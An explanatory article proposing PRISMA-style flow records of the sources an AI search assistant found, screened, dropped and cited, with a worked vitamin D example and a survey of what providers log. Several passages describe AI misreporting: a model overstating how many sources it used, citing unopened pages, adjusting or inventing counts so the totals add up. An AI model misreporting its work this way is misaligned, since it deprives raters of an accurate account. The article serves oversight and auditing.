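# PRISMA-style records of the sources an AI answer considered and dropped

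## What is a PRISMA flow diagram, and what would it mean to attach one to an AI answer?

A PRISMA flow diagram is a chart in a systematic review that counts the sources the reviewers found, discarded at each stage and finally used. A systematic review answers one clearly stated question by collecting the studies that bear on it, and the reviewers record how they searched and selected so that others can check or repeat their work. Many reviews also include a meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of several studies into one estimate. PRISMA, short for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses, is a standard for what such a review must report. Clinicians read systematic reviews to keep up with their field, and guideline writers often start from them.

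Some AI assistants now do a rough version of the same work. They search the web, read some of what they find and write an answer with citations. The proposal is to attach to each answer the counts that a systematic review reports.

### Why the discarded sources matter

A reference list shows only the studies the reviewers used, so readers can't tell from it whether the team found seven studies and used them all or found sixty and kept the seven that agreed with each other.

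*Improving the quality of reports of meta-analyses of randomised controlled trials* (Moher, Cook and colleagues, 1999) gives an example from ovarian cancer, where researchers had compared single-drug treatment with combinations of drugs. The published trials significantly favoured combinations, but the evidence no longer supported that finding when analysts added the trials that had been registered but never published.

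The size of the distortion depends on why the studies are missing. The same paper reports that, in a comparison across 39 meta-analyses, those limited to published trials overestimated the effect of treatment by 12% on average. In a different set of 18 meta-analyses, leaving out trials in languages other than English inflated the effect by only 2%. Journals and investigators tend to publish positive results, so whether a trial is published is related to what it found. Language seems to be much less closely related to the findings. To judge whether the selection of sources has biased an answer, a reader therefore needs the reasons for the exclusions as well as their number.

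A flow diagram helps with part of this. Reviewers who found the unpublished ovarian trials and set them aside would have to list them in a box with a reason. But if they had never looked in the trial register, they would have nothing to list, and the diagram would look just as complete.

### From QUOROM to PRISMA 2020

The diagram came out of dissatisfaction with medical reviews in the 1980s. *Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (Moher, Liberati and colleagues, 2009) describes two surveys from 1987. Mulrow checked 50 review articles from four leading medical journals against eight scientific criteria, and none met all eight. Sacks and colleagues checked 83 meta-analyses for 23 characteristics and found that, on average, the papers adequately reported fewer than eight.

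In October 1996 thirty epidemiologists, clinicians, statisticians and editors met in Chicago to write a standard, the QUOROM statement (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), which *The Lancet* published in 1999. It had a checklist and the first version of the flow diagram, which gave the numbers of trials identified, included and excluded, with the reasons for exclusion. Moher and colleagues were open about how much of this was judgement. They had research evidence for only eight of the checklist's 18 items, and they cited none for the item that calls for the diagram. Students, doctors and faculty who tried the checklist and diagram mostly thought they would improve reporting, but this doesn't show that they did.

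A meeting in Ottawa in 2005 led to the first PRISMA statement, published in 2009. The new name also covered systematic reviews that do no statistical pooling. The diagram now had four phases: identification, screening, eligibility and inclusion. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 60,000 publications had cited the 2009 statement by August 2020, and cites observational studies that link its use to more complete reporting.

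*PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) describes two problems with the 2009 diagram. First, it had a box for records from "other sources", such as websites and reference lists, but many teams entered only the items that had already met their criteria, so the count left out everything they had looked at and rejected from those sources. Second, the end of the diagram went straight from a number of documents to a number of studies. Some teams reported assessing 50 documents, excluding 40 and including eight studies, and left the reader to guess that two of the eight studies had each appeared in two documents.

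### Records, reports and studies

PRISMA 2020, the current version, distinguishes between records, reports, and studies. A record is the title or abstract (or both) of a document as listed in a database or on a website. A report is the document itself, such as a journal article, preprint, conference abstract, trial register entry, or government paper. A study is the investigation the document describes, such as a clinical trial with a defined group of participants.

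One study can produce many reports. A trial's three-month results might appear in one article and its two-year results in another, and a review that uses both has two reports and one study. One report can also appear as several records when different databases list the same article, and the extra records are duplicates. Similar abstracts that a team sent to two conferences are not duplicates under PRISMA 2020, because they are separate reports.

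### The boxes in order

The template that Page and colleagues provide runs from top to bottom, with the discarded items branching off to the side.

The diagram starts with records identified, meaning everything the searches returned. Reviewers should give the number for each database if they can. The companion guide, *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021), explains that this lets someone who repeats a search see whether they get the same number.

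The diagram then lists records removed before screening on three lines: duplicates, records that automation tools marked as ineligible, and records that the team removed for other reasons. The automation line is new in the 2020 version. It covers, for instance, records that a machine-learning classifier discards before anyone has read them because they don't look like randomised trials.

The next box gives the number of records screened, with the number excluded beside it. Screening means deciding from the title or abstract whether a document is worth retrieving. Under a footnote to the diagram, teams that used automation at this stage report how many records a person excluded and how many the software excluded. Under the guide, teams also report how many people screened each record, because a single screener is quicker but more likely to miss relevant studies.

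From this point, the diagram shows the number of reports instead of records. Reports sought for retrieval are the documents the reviewers tried to obtain. Reports not retrieved are the ones they couldn't get, for example because no library held the journal, an author never replied or a link was broken.

Reports assessed for eligibility are the documents that someone read against the review's criteria. The diagram shows the excluded reports beside them, with a count for each reason. A separate PRISMA 2020 item requires reviewers to cite excluded studies that might seem to qualify and explain why they left them out. One example in the PRISMA guide is a review that names all seven trials it excluded, two of them because they tested stents rather than balloon treatments.

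The last box holds the studies included in the review, and on a separate line the number of reports that describe them.

In one real review described in the guide, the reviewers found 1,333 records, screened 1,092 after removing duplicates, and read 34 documents in full. They included six papers, fewer than one in two hundred of the records they had found. A reader given only the six references could not tell how many records the reviewers had found, screened or read.

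The template has a second, parallel column for sources outside databases and registers, including websites. That column has no screening box and goes straight from records identified to reports sought. On a strict reading, an assistant's web search belongs in that column. The proposal uses the first column instead because an assistant can drop a search result based on its title and snippet (the few lines of text below the title), and a record without a screening stage would omit those decisions.

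### The assistant and the person who judges it

In the documentation for its search tool, Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains that the model issues one or more queries and receives results that each contain a title, an address and a snippet. The model then writes an answer with citations. If the first results are not enough, it can reword the query and search again. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* recommends a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) for questions that need several sources, because it can refine its searches as it reads.

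The user sees much less than what passed through the loop. According to OpenAI, a response by default contains the text with inline citations and a list of the cited URLs. This is the 2009 leak again, because the list has only the sources that made it to the end.

A rater is a person who judges AI answers, either to evaluate a system or to produce feedback for training it. A rater who has only the answer and its citations can open the cited pages and check whether they support the text, but can't tell whether the assistant also read pages that contradicted the answer.

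There is some evidence, though dated, on how many sources AI answers leave uncited. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed about 14,000 answers that 11 search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. For Sonar, Perplexity's search model, the median answer had ten pages in its search log and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable citation in 92% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o models seemed to do best, with a median of two pages logged and two cited, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs to little more than the pages the answers cited.

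Strauss and colleagues are concerned about publishers who get no credit, and they treat every logged page as relevant to the answer. This doesn't tell a rater why a page went uncited. Sonar's five uncited pages could have been used without acknowledgement, been useless, or disagreed with the answer. A total doesn't separate these cases, but an honest count by stage, with reasons, would. They recommend that providers expose a standard trace of every retrieval step along with the sources finally cited, which would supply most of the data for such a count.

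### A constructed example

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether vitamin D supplements prevent falls in people over 65. The record below is invented but follows the proposed form.

| PRISMA box | Count | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records identified | 60 | Three searches, 20 results each |
| Duplicates removed | 14 | Repeat listings of the same page |
| Records screened | 46 | Judged on title and snippet |
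| Records excluded | 31 | Supplement shops, news items, pages on other conditions |
| Reports sought | 15 | Pages the assistant tried to open |
| Reports not retrieved | 2 | One paywall, one page that failed to load |
| Reports assessed | 13 | Pages the assistant read |
| Reports excluded, with reasons | 6 | Three on younger people, two with no comparison group, one that measured vitamin D in the blood but not falls |
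| Reports included | 7 | Pages the answer uses and cites |

Each number follows from the ones above it by subtraction, so a reader can catch some mistakes without opening any pages. PRISMA's footnote asks for separate counts of the records excluded by people and by automation tools. Software made every exclusion here, so all 31 screened-out records would go in the second count.

Besides the seven citations in the answer, the record shows a rater that the searches found 39 other pages, 46 in all, that the answer didn't use. Most of the 39 are probably of no interest, but the eight that the assistant picked out and then didn't use are worth checking. If one of the two it never opened was a large trial, the answer is missing evidence and its text might not mention the gap. If the six it rejected mostly reported no benefit and the seven it cited all reported some, the stated reasons for rejection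 deserve a second look. To check either possibility, the rater needs the addresses of those eight pages as well as the numbers, for the same reason that PRISMA requires reviewers to name the studies they came close to including.

Seven is the number of reports cited. If two of them described the same trial, the answer would rest on six studies, and a rater who treated the citations as seven independent confirmations would overestimate the evidence for it.

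PRISMA governs how reviewers report a review. Page and colleagues write that it "should not be used to assess the conduct or methodological quality" of one, and other tools exist for that. The vitamin D record could be accurate in every box even if its three searches were badly worded. However, Moher and colleagues noted in 2009 that reporting and conduct are closely intertwined in systematic reviews, and that when reviewers fail to report whether they assessed the risk of bias in their studies, readers may take the omission as a sign of poor work.

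## What would count as identified, screened, excluded and used when an assistant searches the web?

An invented record, like the one on vitamin D and falls, can have an exact number in every box. For a real assistant, someone first has to decide which software events add to which count. PRISMA is of limited help because it is written for people who work through database hits stage by stage, while an assistant can skip or merge stages.

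### Matching the boxes to events in the software

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe the simplest assistant that can research a question. It can send a query to a search engine and get back the top *k* results, fetch the text of a page from its address, or stop and write the answer. A flow record for such an assistant has to take its numbers from the searches, fetches and citations, since those are the events that software can log.

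The definitions below follow from that description. They are a proposal and not part of PRISMA.

| PRISMA box | Event in an assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Records identified | A search returns a result (added up over all queries) |
| Duplicates removed | The result repeats a page that an earlier result listed |
| Removed by automation tools | Filtering code drops the result before the model sees it |
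| Records screened | The title and snippet reach the model |
| Records excluded | The assistant never tries to open the page |
| Reports sought | The assistant tries to open the page |
| Reports not retrieved | The attempt returns an error or no usable text |
| Reports assessed | Text from the page itself reaches the model |
| Reports excluded | The model received the text and the answer doesn't cite the page |
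| Reports included | The model received the text and the answer cites the page |

The software that runs the search can produce nearly all of these counts, so nobody has to trust the model to count. Limited evidence suggests this matters. Agent Ecosystem Testing, an independent tester's project on GitHub, compared the number of sources an OpenAI search model reported using with the citations in its answers over a handful of runs. The model frequently gave a higher number. Some of the mismatch may not be error, because the model could have read pages it didn't cite, but the interface returned no list of pages consulted to check the number against.

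### Where a list of results ends

A reviewer who searches a medical database gets every record that matches the query, and the total depends on the query and the database. A web search engine ranks pages, and the assistant's software takes the top *k*, almost always leaving out another result just below the cutoff.

In the vitamin D example, three queries with 20 results each identified 60 records. With *k* set to 10, the same queries would have identified 30. If every page the assistant opened was in the top ten of its list, the assistant would have read the same evidence and written the same answer, but the longer record would look like a more thorough search. The number identified therefore depends partly on a software setting, and a reader can interpret it only if the record also gives the number of queries and the cut-off for each, as in "three queries, top 20 of each". PRISMA's request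 for a separate count per database serves the same purpose.

Even the developer can't always see the cut-off. OpenAI lets developers choose how much text from search results reaches the model (low, medium or high), but warns that the setting doesn't guarantee any particular number of sources. The number of queries also varies. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, a question about one fact typically takes one to three searches, and research that compares several things can take ten or more. Developers can also cap the number of searches.

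Some pages never get onto the list. OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to as many as 100 sites or block as many as 100. One of its examples, a question about the drug semaglutide, limits the search to five sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization. No box in the flow diagram would show what this restriction removed, because the search never returns those results. The record would have to state the restriction separately, much as a review states which databases the team searched.

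In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude by default writes and runs a short program that filters the results, and only what the program keeps enters Claude's context window (the text it can take into account at one time). A result the program throws out has been identified but not screened, so it belongs on PRISMA's line for records that automation tools marked as ineligible. PRISMA fits less well when the program keeps two paragraphs of a page and discards the rest, because it has no box for part of a record.

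### The same page under several addresses

When an assistant rewords a query, many of the same pages come back. The software can catch most of the repeats by comparing addresses, but it has to clean up the addresses first. In their study of 2025 search models, Strauss and colleagues removed everything after the basic address, such as a tracking number, and then looked for matches. This rule would wrongly merge different articles on sites that use that part of the address to say which article to show.

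One format that Google documents for its Gemini models can make the comparison harder, because source links go through a Google address and each title is only the site's name. Two links titled "aljazeera.com" could lead to the same article or different ones, and a developer would have to follow them to find out.

Matching web addresses also fails to show that a trial's abstract on PubMed and the full article on the journal's site are duplicates. They are two records of the same report, so an assistant that cites both has cited one report twice. Reviewers following PRISMA would remove one of the records.

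### What counts as reading a page

Yu and colleagues describe an assistant as screening snippets and then opening pages, just as a reviewer screens abstracts and then reads articles. Some products don't separate the two steps. Anthropic's basic search, without the filtering code, puts every result into the model's context window with content from the page attached, so the model never sees only a title and a snippet.

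The assistant might not fetch any pages either. According to Anthropic's guide *Web fetch tool*, Claude opens pages when a request points to a specific page or document, but not for open-ended questions that name none. A question about vitamin D and falls names no page, so the assistant may well answer it from search results alone. The record would then show 60 results, 46 of them distinct, all 46 assessed, seven cited and 39 not cited. The boxes for screening and for reports sought would be empty, and the reader couldn't tell the supplement shops from the eight pages that looked promising.

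An assistant with a separate fetch step can still cite a page it never opened. Yu and colleagues list this among the errors of search agents as "surface-level skimming", in which the agent relies on snippets and doesn't open or check the source. A systematic review isn't supposed to include a study based on a few lines in a search result, so PRISMA has no box for this. The record would need an extra line for pages cited from the snippet alone, which a rater would probably want to see first.

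When an assistant tries to open a page and fails, the software usually reports why. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists error codes, including ones for a page that returned an error, a page blocked by the developer's settings, a file that was neither text nor PDF, and an assistant that had used up its allowance of fetches. Yu and colleagues' list of failures also includes sites that block automated visitors. All of these belong under reports not retrieved, but they mean different things to a reader. A dead link is mostly bad luck, but if medical publishers block automated visitors more often than supplement sellers do, the missing pages will tend to be the better evidence. An assistant that ran out of fetches could have read more if the developer had allowed it.

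A successful fetch may deliver only part of a document. In its guide to the fetch tool, Anthropic estimates that a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), but the guide's sample settings cut off fetched documents at 100,000 tokens. With those settings, the model would miss the last fifth of the paper, and the software would still log one page read. A reviewer who reports assessing a full text is claiming to have read it all, so an assistant's record should mark pages that reached the model incomplete.

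### Pages that the assistant used and didn't cite

"Used" is the hardest of the four terms to define, because software can log searches, fetches and citations but not a page's influence on the answer. The table therefore defines it by citation, which is easy to apply but sometimes wrong.

Anthropic's search tool always produces citations, but its fetch tool produces them only if the developer turns them on. With citations off, an assistant could take its main finding from a page it had fetched, and the count of included reports would leave that page out. Yu and colleagues describe the opposite problem, "observation neglect", in which an agent retrieves useful evidence and then ignores it. Both pages would be recorded as read but not cited, even though only the first shaped the answer.

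Listing pages that an assistant read but did not cite under "reports excluded" suggests that someone assessed and rejected them, as a review team does. The assistant may never have made that decision, so "read, not cited" is a more accurate label. Any reason given beside it comes from the model's own account.

Some AI research assistants divide a question among subagents, separate instances of a model that each search for one part and send a summary to the lead model, which writes the answer. The lead model may not see any of the pages, or even the addresses of those a subagent rejected. A record of only what the lead model received would therefore count summaries instead of reports.

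It makes more sense to count every page that reached any of the models, removing duplicates across models. If three subagents each read five pages, and one page is common to all three, the assistant has read 13 distinct pages. If one subagent drops a page but the answer cites it because of another subagent's summary, the page counts as included. This works only if the software keeps a search log for each subagent. Anthropic already does something similar for searches that run inside a program, labeling each search with the program that made it.

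### Pages logged and pages cited in 2025

Strauss and colleagues tried to measure how many pages assistants read without citing. They used data from LMArena, a site where people put a question to two AI models and compare the answers. The set covers about 7,000 questions from 3,642 users. The 11 models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and Perplexity's Sonar. After cleaning, 13,929 answers remained.

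For each answer, they subtracted the number of distinct pages cited from the number of distinct pages in the model's search log. They rebuilt both counts from the raw logs because they found errors in the ones LMArena supplied. They discarded numbered citations that led to nothing and citations of pages that weren't in the log.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
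| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median difference | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no page in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |

They also report that Gemini and Sonar each leave about three pages uncited on an average query. That estimate is for a standardised question with five pages in the log. The typical Sonar answer had ten, so the estimate understates how many pages it left uncited.

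It isn't clear which PRISMA box the "pages in the log", including Sonar's ten, belong to. Strauss and colleagues use "searched", "read" and "consumed" interchangeably, assuming that the provider had already filtered out irrelevant pages. The pages are records identified if the log held everything the search returned, but reports assessed if it held only pages whose text the model received.

The number of uncited pages also depends a lot on how the provider sets up the search. Strauss and colleagues compared models on the same questions and found that each extra page in a model's log came with 0.19 to 0.45 more citations, depending on the model. Most of this variation was between versions from the same company, with Sonar's basic pro version near the bottom and its reasoning versions at the top. A rater who compared two assistants by their number of uncited pages would partly be comparing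 product settings.

Overall, 15.6% of the answers had no page in the log, although every model was in search mode. Strauss and colleagues mostly treat these as answers that the model wrote from its training data, but they allow that the logs might be incomplete. For OpenAI, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. According to OpenAI's current guide, a search model in Chat Completions, its older interface for developers, always retrieves information from the web before it answers. If that was also true in early 2025, the model did search for some of the 24% of GPT-4o answers with no logged page. However, Agent Ecosystem Testing reports that a small GPT-4o search model skipped the search in two of three runs on a question about a fixed fact. Chat Completions doesn't show when a search takes place, so the tester presumably had to infer this. A flow record with a zero in its first box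 would need to show whether the assistant didn't search, searched and found nothing, or searched without keeping a log.

### Did OpenAI's logs leave pages out?

Strauss and colleagues have three reasons for thinking that OpenAI trimmed GPT-4o's logs. The match between log and citations was suspiciously close. About 7% of the pages GPT-4o cited weren't in its log, so the log was missing at least some pages that the model seemed to have information about. And when they tried OpenAI's search in the ordinary user interface, it showed far more page visits.

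The 7% is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Strauss and colleagues acknowledge, the model could have produced those addresses from its training data without visiting the pages. Whether or not it visited them, a flow record would show them as included without ever having been identified. The user-interface test was limited and concerned a different product, but a user on OpenAI's developer forum also reported, in *Getting the real sources from API*, that the API returned only the addresses in the answer while ChatGPT in the browser showed others too.

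OpenAI's current documentation suggests a simple explanation. It lists complete source lists as unsupported for search models in Chat Completions. If LMArena ran the GPT-4o models through that interface, which seems likely from the models' names, then the search log Strauss and colleagues had may have been just the list of cited pages. In that case, OpenAI would never have supplied a log, rather than supplying a trimmed one. Either way, the zero in the table is almost no evidence of how many pages GPT-4o read.

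Something similar may have happened with Gemini. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, a reference page for developers, describes a list of "supporting references" that arrives separately from the answer, and a second list that links each reference to the passages it supports. If those references were what Strauss and colleagues found in Gemini's logs, then Google had credited the median answer's four uncited pages in the data and left it to the developer to display them. The 92% of Gemini answers with no clickable citation would then look less like a refusal to give credit, and the four pages would count as used rather than excluded.

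### What the providers disclose in 2026

OpenAI's newer Responses interface lets developers request a "sources" field, which OpenAI describes as the complete list of addresses the model consulted. According to OpenAI, this list is often longer than the list of citations. The response also logs each search, usually with its queries, and, for reasoning models, each page the model opened.

"Consulted" could mean that the search returned a page or that the model read it. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, and its documentation page *OutputWebSearchServerToolItemAction* describes the matching field as addresses returned by the search provider. On that reading, the list is close to records identified and would have 46 distinct addresses in the vitamin D example. If it means pages the model read, the list would have 13.

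| PRISMA box | OpenAI (Responses) | Anthropic | Google (Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search queries | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Records identified | Possibly the source list | Every result, with title and address | None described |
| Reports sought | Pages opened, for reasoning models | Fetch requests | None described |
| Reports not retrieved | None described | Fetch errors, with a code | None described |
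| Reports assessed | Possibly the source list | Text of fetched pages | None described |
| Reasons for exclusion | None described | None described | None described |
| Reports included | Cited addresses | Cited addresses, with a short quotation | Cited addresses |

Anthropic's fields come closest to the PRISMA boxes. Its response lists all the results for each query, and a failed search returns an error while a search with no matches returns an empty list, so a developer can tell the two apart. But the page content that comes with a search result is encrypted, so a rater can see which page the model received but not which words. When code filters the results, the developer sees the results and the code's output, and would have to work out from these which results the code dropped. A developer can also choose to leave the results of such searches out of the response, which would remove the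 "identified" box from the record.

Google describes a much shorter trail for Gemini: the queries, a snippet of web-page code that displays search suggestions, and the citations. A record built from these would show how many sources were used but almost nothing about those identified, screened or excluded. Older Gemini models also gave a score between 0 and 1 for how well each reference supported the answer, but Google Cloud notes that the list of scores is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later. Strauss and colleagues instead want providers to attach a relevance score to every page retrieved, so that anyone could check whether the ignored pages scored as high as the cited ones.

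The descriptions of Perplexity come from companies and users who build on its models. AIsa's *Sonar*, a reseller's guide, describes two fields, "citations" and "search_results", as both holding the web sources used for the answer. Perplexity also sells search without a model to write the answer. According to TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, the documentation for a software library that connects to this service, each result comes with a title, an address, a snippet and sometimes a date. Developers who build an assistant on a service like that can log every stage, because their own software runs the searches and opens the pages.

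Developers receive all these fields, but a rater sees only what the developer displays. In *Display Perplexity Sonar citations in responses*, a user of Pickaxe, a platform for building AI tools, complains that Pickaxe receives Sonar's source lists with every response but doesn't show them, so readers see citation numbers without the sources they refer to. OpenAI and Anthropic both require developers to show citations to readers, but they don't require them to show the pages that the assistant read and left out.

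## Which equations must the counts satisfy, and which errors do they catch?

Each stage of the diagram starts with the sources that the previous stage kept, so the nine counts in a flow record must satisfy four equations.

| Equation | Vitamin D record |
| --- | --- |
| Records screened = records identified − records removed | 46 = 60 − 14 |
| Reports sought = records screened − records excluded | 15 = 46 − 31 |
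| Reports assessed = reports sought − reports not retrieved | 13 = 15 − 2 |
| Reports included = reports assessed − reports excluded | 7 = 13 − 6 |

"Records removed" combines the template's three lines for records discarded before screening. The vitamin D record has 14 duplicates and nothing on the other two lines.

Some boxes in the PRISMA template also give a count for each type of source or each reason for exclusion, and these counts must add up to the box's total. In the vitamin D record, the counts for the three searches must add up to 60, and the counts for the three reasons for exclusion must add up to six.

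### Every source ends in one place

Adding the four equations together cancels the counts of records screened, reports sought and reports assessed, leaving 60 = 14 + 31 + 2 + 6 + 7. Of the 60 search results, 14 were duplicates, 31 were excluded at screening, two wouldn't open, six were excluded after reading and seven were used in the answer.

Mathematicians call this a partition, meaning the groups cover every source and don't overlap. A record breaks the rule if a source is missing from all five groups or appears in two of them. *Artificial intelligence and twice-exceptional (2e) learners in educational settings*, a review about gifted students who also have a disability, applies the rule explicitly by giving each record read in full one reason for exclusion and showing each record in the diagram exactly once.

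### Five of the nine numbers are free

Four equations link the nine counts, so five of them can take any value. Someone could make up five whole numbers for the places where a source can end up and get the other four counts by addition. Pages cited plus pages rejected gives reports assessed, adding the pages that wouldn't open gives reports sought, and so on up to records identified. The resulting counts satisfy all four equations even if no search was run.

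Adding detail doesn't make a record harder to invent. Subtotals for three searches and three reasons for dropping sources add six numbers but only two equations. The record then has 15 numbers and six equations, so someone inventing it can choose nine of the numbers freely.

Schematex's *PRISMA 2020 count consistency*, a guide from the makers of a diagram-drawing tool, works through a fictional review. It subtracts 254 duplicates from 1,234 database records and adds 56 records from other sources, which leaves 1,036 records screened. The guide then traces the counts to 23 included studies and scores the diagram five out of five, with the subtotal of exclusion reasons as the fifth check. The example is meant to teach the arithmetic, but it also shows that invented counts can pass every check.

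A rater can check two of an assistant's counts against something outside the record. The number of reports included must equal the number of distinct pages the answer cites. The number of records identified can't exceed the number of queries multiplied by the cut-off for each, so three searches limited to the top 20 can't produce more than 60 records. Rethlefsen and Page give human reviewers a similar limit. Because Google and Google Scholar show at most 1,000 results per search, a diagram should never report more than that for one search.

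### Three altered versions of the vitamin D record

The table shows the vitamin D record beside three altered versions, all of which still have seven cited pages.

| PRISMA box | Original | One miscount | Ten results not logged | Invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records identified | 60 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Duplicates removed | 14 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Records screened | 46 | 45 | 36 | 63 |
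| Records excluded | 31 | 31 | 21 | 44 |
| Reports sought | 15 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| Reports not retrieved | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Reports assessed | 13 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Reports excluded | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Reports included | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Equations broken | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Any single wrong number breaks at least one equation. If the number of records screened is given as 45 instead of 46, two equations fail, because 60 minus 14 isn't 45 and 45 minus 31 isn't 15. The numbers of records screened, reports sought and reports assessed are each the result of one equation and the starting point of the next. Each of the other six numbers appears in only one equation.

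If there is only one error, the pattern of failures helps to locate it. When two neighbouring equations fail, the number they share is wrong. If the second equation fails alone, the number of records excluded is wrong. If the fourth fails alone, the number of reports excluded or the number included is wrong, and the rater can count the citations to find out which.

Errors can offset each other so that the equations still hold. If someone miscounts the records screened as 45 and then fills in the neighbouring boxes by subtraction, they will report 15 duplicates and 30 exclusions, and the counts will add up.

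In the next version, the software has failed to log ten of the results that the assistant excluded at screening, perhaps because it didn't save part of a subagent's log. The equations still hold because the ten are missing from every box they should have passed through. This is true whether they were supplement shops or trials that contradicted the answer. A rater who knows that the assistant ran three searches with a limit of 20 results each might wonder why the record shows only 50, but a search can return fewer results than its limit.

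The last version is entirely made up. It lists four searches with 20 results each and nine pages rejected, five for one reason and four for another, so the subtotals add up too. The inventor kept the number of included reports at seven because the rater can see seven citations. The made-up search also looks more thorough than the real one.

### Mismatches that are not mistakes

Some correct records fail a subtraction check, usually because the checker subtracted counts of different kinds of things or overlooked a box.

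The fourth equation counts reports, which can outnumber studies. *Consensus‐Building Processes for Implementing Perioperative Care Pathways in Common Elective Surgeries* included 62 studies from 63 articles because two of the articles reported on the same study. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, requires reviewers to group the reports of each study together. In *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)*, it also tells them not to discard the secondary reports, which may have useful information about the study's design. A checker should do the subtraction in reports and treat the number of studies as a separate figure.

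Schematex confuses studies with reports in its own example. Its diagram ends with 23 studies and 25 reports, which the guide explains by noting that one study can have several reports. But the fictional reviewers assessed 214 reports and excluded 191, leaving 23, so the other two were never assessed. The fourth check passes only because the guide compares the 23 remaining reports with the number of studies.

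Reviewers can also have trouble deciding which box a second report of the same study belongs in. One team that reviewed prolotherapy (an injection treatment) for jaw-joint disorders originally counted two conference abstracts as exclusions because they were duplicate publications. The review's *Correction* lowers the number of exclusions from 20 to 18. If the abstracts describe trials that the review includes, they belong with the reports of included studies, and the diagram should end with more reports than studies.

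A second search route can also cause mismatches. PRISMA's two-column template combines the columns only in the last box, so the final count must include studies from both. In *PaCO2 as a Possible Treatable Trait in Acute Respiratory Failure*, the reviewers read 259 full texts, excluded 234 and included 34 studies. The main search supplied 25 of these (259 − 234), and a secondary search supplied the other nine.

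An assistant's record needs a second column for pages it didn't find through search, such as a page whose address was in the user's question or one linked from a page it had already opened. If the assistant opens 15 search results and follows one link, it has sought 16 reports, and the second equation will be off by one unless the link has its own column.

Follow-up questions cause a similar problem, because an assistant may cite a page it read for an earlier answer. PRISMA publishes separate templates for updated reviews, and Page and colleagues suggest an extra box for studies included in the previous version. An assistant's record could have a line for pages carried over from earlier answers.

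Counts sometimes fail to add up because a box is missing. For *Quantitative somatosensory assessments in patients with persistent pain following groin hernia repair*, reviewers screened 1,094 records and excluded 1,046, which leaves 48, but they assessed 47 reports. They may have been unable to get one report and left that out of their summary. They then excluded 23 reports, which leaves 24, and included 25 studies because they found one more by following citations.

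Reasons for exclusion often overlap. If one of the three vitamin D pages on younger people also had no comparison group, and the record counted it under both reasons, the subtotals would add up to seven even though only six pages were excluded. Cochrane requires at least one reason for each excluded study that a review lists, so a study can have several. PRISMA asks for the primary reasons. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review of a tumour test, one reviewer gave each excluded report a single primary reason and a second reviewer checked it.

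Recording one reason per source makes the subtotals add up to the total, but loses any other reasons for rejecting that source. The primary reason may depend on which criterion the reviewer checks first, so a small count for "no comparison group" doesn't mean that few of the rejected pages lacked one. A record could keep every reason and mark one as primary.

### Counts that can't fail

An equation is a check only if someone obtained its numbers separately. Reviewers often rerun their searches shortly before publication, and the old and new results don't add up because databases correct their records and add older material. *Updating search strategies for systematic reviews using EndNote* (Bramer and Bain, 2017) recommends "backward correction", in which reviewers take the number of unique records in the latest search, subtract the number of full texts they have read over the whole project,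 and enter the result in the diagram as the number excluded on title and abstract.

This is a sensible way to report an updated search, but nobody has counted those exclusions, so the second equation can't fail.

Much of an assistant's record would work the same way. Under the definitions proposed here, a page counts as excluded when nothing further happens to it, so the software has to count exclusions by subtraction or by listing the remaining pages, which gives the same number. The second and fourth equations would then always hold.

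The first and third equations can fail because they compare events that the software can log separately. In the third, the number of attempts to open a page must equal the number of errors plus the number of texts delivered to the model. If an assistant tried to open 15 pages and the software logged two errors and 12 texts, one page is unaccounted for.

Schematex recommends that diagram software show users any contradiction in the numbers before drawing anything, rather than accept the contradictory number or silently replace it. For instance, the input might list 1,050 records screened when the arithmetic gives 1,036. Schematex advises against silent correction because it produces a tidy diagram that no longer matches the data. This matters more when an AI model writes its own record, because if the model adjusts a number to make the totals add up, the rater loses the only visible sign of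 the error.

Arithmetic also can't show which of two versions of the counts is true. In a review of physical activity in children, some counts in the text disagreed with those in the diagram. The review's *Correction* keeps the diagram's numbers and describes them as the arithmetically consistent ones. The diagram's numbers also matched the abstract and the search section, which is better evidence, since invented numbers can also add up.

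### Totals against a decision log

A decision log has one row for each source, with its address, what happened to it and why. Counting the rows gives the totals, but the totals don't contain enough information to reconstruct the log.

A rater can use the log to detect all three alterations. Recounting the rows gives 46 records screened, so the 45 is a slip. To detect the ten missing results, the rater can compare the decision log with the search log, the search software's saved list of queries and pages. Ten pages in the search log would have no row in the decision log. Someone who falsely claimed 80 results would need 80 addresses, but the search log has only 60. Sorting the rows by address would also reveal any page that the decision log puts in two places.

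The matching only works if the two logs are produced independently. If the model writes both, it can leave the same ten pages out of each. If the software drops results before saving its own log, as may have happened with the ten missing results, the decision log will match it and the comparison won't reveal the gap.

*Breathing Exercises as Adjunct Therapy in Adult Asthma* (Crespo-Lessmann, Vélez-Segovia and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what happens without a log. The researchers revised their own systematic review and audited its original flow diagram.

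| Step | Original count |
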